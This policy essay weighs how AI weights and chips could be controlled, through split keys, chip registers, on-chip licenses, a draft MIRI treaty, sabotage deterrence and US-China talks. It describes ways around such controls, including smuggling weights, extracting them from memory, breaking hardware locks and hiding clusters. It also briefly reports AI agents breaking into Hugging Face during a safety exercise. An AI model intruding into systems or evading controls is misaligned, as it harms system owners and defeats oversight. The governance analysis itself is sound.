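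The chips stay where they are, and each republic will probably claim those on its soil. Spare parts do not matter yet. Ukraine's parliament took charge of the military units on its territory on the day it declared independence and claimed other Soviet property within three weeks. The staff are less predictable. Some will feel loyal to Capital, like the crews who flew the six bombers to Russia. Ukraine could see that its bombers had gone, but if an engineer drives from Highlands to Capital with a copy of the weights on a portable drive, Highlands might not notice, because it still has the original.

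During the first year, foreign governments press Coast and Highlands to delete their copies and leave Capital as the only holder. These governments can offer the recognition, money and investment that the United States offered the Soviet successors. Coast and Highlands might well accept, especially if they are poor and want to join international organizations. But suppose that each has a 20% chance of secretly keeping a copy, which no inspector could detect. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one keeps a copy is 36%.

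This reverses the risk in the Ukrainian bargain, in which Ukraine gave up its warheads and had to trust the other signatories to keep their word. Here the buyers have to trust Coast, which can take the payment and keep the model. They would probably pay less for that reason, or pay in installments that stop if a copy turns up. They also have no equivalent of the reactor fuel deal, because deleting a file yields nothing they can weigh or use.

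The negotiators could instead count chips. START is a good precedent, since it limited missiles and bombers and only estimated the number of warheads from them, largely because inspectors could verify missiles and bombers more easily. An inspector could confirm that Coast still has its 50,000 H100s, which can run at most about 1,700 copies. The comparison is weaker for small numbers, because the 30 chips that run one copy would fit in a few ordinary server racks, while a single intercontinental missile needs a silo or a very large truck.

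Highlands may lose its engineers by the end of the year. Many of the 40 may come from Capital, much as most officers in Kazakhstan's missile forces were Slavs with ties elsewhere, and Kazakhstan could not rely on them. If 30 of the engineers go home, the other ten could probably keep the finished model running but not train a better one. Those who stay might go unpaid. The Kh-55 sales show that valuable weapons can be smuggled out of a poor country with weak supervision, and a model file is much easier to smuggle than a six-meter missile.

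Spare parts give Highlands something to bargain with. In 1992, the chief designer at Ukraine's missile bureau proposed trading Ukrainian maintenance of Russian missiles for Russian maintenance of the warheads in Ukraine. Highlands could similarly offer parts in return for engineers. Neither side would be under as much pressure as Ukraine was, because neglected chips stop working but don't endanger the people around them the way neglected warheads can.

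If 5% of its chips fail each year and no new ones arrive, Coast can still run nearly 1,300 copies in the fifth year. But if the world's stock of compute keeps growing at its recent rate, Coast's share of it will have fallen to less than 1% of what it was. When production chains broke in the former Soviet Union, factories could use what they had long after they could no longer replace it, which supports this expectation.

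The weights have not changed, but they are worth much less. Open-weight models have recently matched closed ones after four to eight months, so anyone could probably have downloaded an equally good model before the second year. Uranium-235, by contrast, has a half-life of 700 million years, so a bomb's worth stolen in 1992 would still be a bomb's worth today. It is reassuring that a stolen model is most dangerous when it is new, but this depends on developers elsewhere continuing to publish capable models, which they might stop doing because of the danger.

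Governments also change in five years. Lukashenka halted a withdrawal his predecessors had agreed to, and Kuchma announced soon after his election that he wanted to keep 46 missiles with conventional warheads. In both cases the old commitment could still be carried out, because the weapons were either still there or already gone. A new government in Coast might want to honor the promise to delete the model but be unable to find out whether its predecessor had deleted it.

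### With split keys

In the second version, no republic can run the model alone on the first day. Coast and Highlands are much like Ukraine, with custody but no use control. Unlike Moscow, Capital needs a partner too. Any two republics can agree to renew their approval and leave out the third, which would then be subject to decisions made elsewhere, like the "nuclear hostage" Nazarbaev feared Kazakhstan might become. Requiring all three approvals would give each republic the blocking button that Ukraine never got, but any of them could then cut off the hospitals and businesses that use the model.

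The developer has to build this system before the breakup. The Kharkiv engineer's warning applies here, since after independence nobody could add a lock to Coast's machines unless Coast agreed. The developer also has to make sure that headquarters kept no unencrypted copy for its own research. If headquarters did keep one, Capital alone could use the model without permission from the start, while the other two republics would still need permission to use their files.

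The weights are most vulnerable while the machines are still running, because soldiers who occupied the building could keep the power on while specialists tried to extract the decrypted weights from memory. Staff can prevent this by shutting the machines down, which clears the memory and leaves only the encrypted file. This step had no parallel for Soviet missiles, because switching off a launch center did not make a warhead any harder to take apart.

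Over the first year, the split makes a promise to disarm more credible. Suppose again that Coast and Highlands agree to leave the model to Capital, and that each has a 20% chance of secretly keeping its encrypted file and its share of the key. Neither can use what it kept on its own, so they can run the model without Capital only if both cheat. The chance that both cheat is 4%, compared with 36% in the first version, and they would also have to admit to each other that they had cheated. The 4% is too low if they planned the deception together, and it leaves out the risk that Capital colludes with one of them.

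But a share of a key is only a number, so handing it over does not prove that the republic kept no copy. Split keys reduce the harm a hidden copy can do, but they do not let inspectors count copies.

Coast might spend the year trying to break the hardware. Both sides of the dispute over whether Ukraine could have taken control of its missiles accept that it would have needed time, and a lock that holds for a year would similarly give negotiators a year to work. But Ukraine would have had to master the controls of each type of missile and then maintain the warheads, all for a fixed number of aging weapons. If Coast extracts the weights once, it can make any number of copies, and any later agreement about keys becomes pointless.

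The key system also depends on spare parts and staff. A replacement chip cannot receive the weights until someone adds it to the list of approved machines. If that also requires the agreement of two republics, Capital and Highlands could refuse to approve Coast's replacements and let its capacity shrink by 5% a year. Russia had similar leverage over Ukraine because it serviced the warheads. The republics would also have to worry about whether the few people who operate the key servers were loyal, as Kyiv did about missile commanders who had not taken its oath.

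By the fifth year, one republic may have lost its share of the key or elected a president who refuses to cooperate. The other two can still run the model if any two of the three shares are enough, but if all three are required, no one can run it.

By then the three republics may no longer care. Ukraine improved its terms by waiting from 1991 to 1994, because the uranium in its warheads kept its value and the United States still badly wanted the warheads removed. Highlands would lose by waiting that long, because its share controls access to a particular model. Once a comparable model is free to download, the other republics have no reason to pay for Highlands' approval. Highlands would have to settle within the first few months, while its new government was still deciding who was in charge of the data center.

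## Agreements to control dispersed capacity jointly

The three republics in the hypothetical breakup had one model and 100,000 chips to bargain over. Governments that wanted to control advanced AI worldwide would have to agree about more than 17 million H100-equivalents, most of them privately owned.

Such an agreement requires the parties to declare what they hold, someone to check the declarations, a limit on use, and some response when a party breaks the limit. The Lisbon Protocol could build on the counts of Soviet missiles already made under START, but no comparable register of AI chips exists.

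### How the work grows

Verification gets harder as more states join an agreement. If every state checks every other, twenty states have 190 pairs to cover, compared with one pair for two states. A joint inspectorate would reduce the work, but each state would have to trust inspectors whom its rivals helped choose.

The number of sites matters even more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calculates how quickly clusters of different sizes could perform 10²⁴ operations, its proposed limit for a training run. The table adds the number of sites of each size needed to hold the world's stock at the end of 2025.

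| H100-equivalents per site | Sites needed for the world's stock | Time for one site to reach 10²⁴ operations | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 171 | 3 hours | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1,710 | 28 hours | Yes |
| 1,000 | 17,100 | 12 days | Not reliably |
| 100 | 171,000 | 4 months | No |
| 16 | 1.1 million | 2 years | No |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), by comparison, monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities.

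Splitting a secret project across several sites can also make it easier for inspectors to find. Suppose inspectors are allowed to visit 20 suspicious buildings in a country each year, chosen at random from a list of 200. If the project occupies one building on the list, they have a 10% chance of finding it. If it is divided among ten, they have a 66% chance of finding at least one, which may lead them to the rest. But smaller sites are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings, so the list may have to be longer. If it grows to 5,000, the chance of finding at least one of the ten falls to 4%.

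A state that stays outside the agreement still benefits from any safety that the others' restraint provides, and once it catches up, it would have the best models. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next contender would probably need a couple of years.

The usual remedy is to deny chips to the outsider, which, as with CoCom, works only if every supplier joins in. The remedy is weaker if the parties to the agreement also stop expanding their compute, because the outsider's share of the world's total then hardly changes.

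### A register of chips

Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote a full draft treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. They think superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. The treaty would halt its development until developers could proceed safely, which might take decades.

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times that many, and the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk is ten times as high. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval, and smaller ones do not. Developers could keep using existing models but could use no more than 10²³ operations to retrain them.

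To enforce these limits, each state would have 120 days to find every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed or memory and report its location, chip types and serial numbers. States would then update this register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic because, according to the draft's appendix, states would not finish registering the smallest clusters until the second year.

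Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. But it would affect anyone who wanted a private copy of Kimi K3, which needs at least 20 H100s and so would have to be in a monitored facility.

Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are, with cameras and inspectors added. Owners of clusters smaller than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips into shared facilities and use them remotely. The plan would therefore gather chips into fewer buildings but leave them in the countries that have them now.

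An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement, and either member could veto any decision. Every training run that needed approval, even one at a university in Brazil, would require written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, so the two countries would jointly control these runs. If each inspector had a 90% chance of agreeing to a harmless run, independently of the other, 81% of such runs would go ahead. The volunteers who trained Pluralis-8B, using about 2.6 × 10²² operations, could not have complied, because inspectors could not have been present at all 330 of their machines, which were in different places.

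The two council members are the parties best placed to cheat. A surprise inspection of a suspicious site needs the council's unanimous consent, so either member could block an inspection on its own territory. To make up for this, the draft relies on the two members' spies and on whistleblowers, to whom the parties would offer asylum.

A host government could also break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors. With 100,000 H100s at one site, it could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two months. Scher and colleagues accept that this leaves little time to respond. If the parties instead destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the AI services they already have. The draft would let the parties keep their chips and depends on the others to respond quickly to a violation, first with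 sanctions and, if necessary, by disrupting the violator's work.

Non-members could not buy chips or the machines that make them. This ban would depend on Taiwan, where TSMC is based, but Taiwan's status would make it very awkward for it to sign a treaty with China. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement that also includes the United States.

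### Permission built into the chip

Inspectors would have less to do if the chips enforced the limit. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes chips that report how much computing they do to both a custodian in their own country and a new international agency. The member states would agree on a limit with the agency, which could lower it as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues list a stronger option, in which the Executive Council could remotely disable chips whose use it could not verify.

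Two governments could jointly control a chip built to run only under a license from both. Each government signs a message that allows that particular chip a set number of operations, such as 10²¹. The chip checks both signatures, counts its operations and stops when it reaches the total. An H100 working at half its top 8-bit speed would use up this license in about 12 days. The chips could remain in any number of countries, because each one counts its own operations.

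Counting a chip's operations doesn't show what they are for. A chip running a model that answers hospital patients' questions may perform as many as one training a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, since training with the methods of 2025 needs much faster links than running a finished model. Low-communication training methods such as DiLoCo weaken this safeguard.

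The owner of a chip could defect by breaking into the hardware. The manufacturer could defect by secretly building in a way to bypass the license, and a government that bought American chips would have reason to suspect this. Either signatory could also let the licenses lapse for political reasons, so both governments would have the kind of switch that President Macron objected to one government having.

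The mechanism is also not ready to use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a version able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they hope engineers could then adapt existing chips within one or two years. If every new chip had the lock and the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, 84% of all compute would be locked after two years. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many unlocked chips remain rather than on this percentage, and all the old ones would still exist.

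### One project with several owners

States could instead agree to build advanced AI only in a jointly owned project. This option would centralize assets the most, since the leading chips, weights and engineers would all be in one organization. Members would have to stop comparable work at home, and they would still need inspectors in each country to verify this.

The weights are the hardest part to arrange. If every member takes home a full copy, each can use the model without the others' agreement. The host country could seize the project's machines if the model stays on them. Splitting the decryption keys among the members would make a seizure less useful, but only if nobody had kept an unencrypted copy. Staff can also leave with what they know, as Khan did when he left URENCO's Dutch contractor, and a member could quietly use its returning engineers in its own program. If the project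 built a model far more powerful than any other, whoever controlled its governing board would have the kind of sole control that people worried about AI-enabled coups fear.

The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946, in the Baruch Plan. An international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear work, and no state could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto, and the plan failed. A multinational AI project would face the same argument over timing, because the state with the best model would have to decide when to hand it over.

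Scher and colleagues list an internationally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting the halt they propose.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might restrain one another without any agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the major powers may soon face what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state came close to AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, so no state would have much reason to try. The rivals could begin with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and bomb the data centers as a last resort. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing this situation and how to keep it stable,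 not recommending attacks.

Dispersal makes a project harder to disable. Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of disabling any one site. If the project has five sites and the attacker must disable all of them, the chance of success falls to 33%. The number of sites the attacker must disable depends on the training method, since a run that uses Decoupled DiLoCo can continue without the sites it has lost.

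Smaller sites are also harder to detect. If spies have a 50% chance of noticing each of five sites, they will notice at least one 97% of the time but all five only 3% of the time. A rival would then know that the project existed without knowing where most of it was. The rival could not credibly threaten a limited strike, and might decide to attack early or hit many more targets. Some of those targets could be in countries that had no part in the conflict. Iranian drones, for example, damaged Amazon's data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain.

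In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) object that deterrence by sabotage is stable only while states can monitor and interfere with one another's projects. Both are probably possible while leading models need many thousands of chips, but that could change. They add that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival governments to get in. Dispersal makes both requirements harder to meet.

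According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Barnett and Scher, who favor a negotiated halt, rate the risk of war, in their own judgment, as high under a threat of sabotage and low under a halt.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect. A government knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, it would have to decide that a rival's training run had become intolerable before the model had done anything, and the rival might believe that the run was routine.

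### Can anyone count and cap AI?

There is a strong case that AI cannot be limited in the way START limited missiles. Nobody can count copies of a model, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models using more than 10²⁴ operations, many of them with published weights. Their draft does not try to recall these. Chips can be counted, but the same chip can do both harmless and dangerous work, whereas a long-range nuclear missile has only one purpose.

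A fixed cap also becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, a developer could match Grok 4 in less than six years without exceeding the limit of 10²⁴ operations.

They reply that large amounts of compute can be found and counted, and that the most capable models still need large amounts. Current figures support this. A secret cluster of 1,000 H100s would take about 16 years to repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's. A cluster of 10,000 would take 19 months, but satellites can probably spot a cluster that large. Sales records provide another check.

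But those records already have large gaps. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents. A tenth of that, gathered in one place, could do as much computation in about six weeks as was used to train Grok 4. A site that big would be visible, but its owner might pass it off as an ordinary data center, so inspectors would have to get inside.

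Progress in algorithms is the more serious problem. After three more years at the same rate, the 1,000 hidden chips would need seven months instead of 16 years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes training more efficient, and to check compliance by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. They estimate that the leading companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, few enough to follow. But they concede that research on a different kind of AI might need only a few people and ordinary hardware. A cap on large training runs looks verifiable for several years, but making it last for decades would depend on the research ban, which is much harder to check.

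### What the United States and China have agreed

On September 25, 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI". The purpose of the dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither text mentions any limits.

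The planned US-China incident channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects one trigger to be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Triolo says each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and then the two governments would have to agree on which incidents to share.

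Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi telling Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, which is a proposal rather than an agreement. It is unclear whether the dialogue's planned November meeting took place.

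Scher and colleagues outline a path to their treaty in stages, which helps show how far these talks have gone. The first stage includes a joint declaration by the two leaders. The second includes secure channels between officials, confidential yearly reports on the location and capacity of data centers, and advance notice of the largest training runs. The two governments have announced neither the reports nor the advance notice. Nothing in the published texts requires either government to declare chips, admit inspectors or limit training runs.

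Other policies are dividing the two countries. The American rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centers abroad took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. VOA also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.
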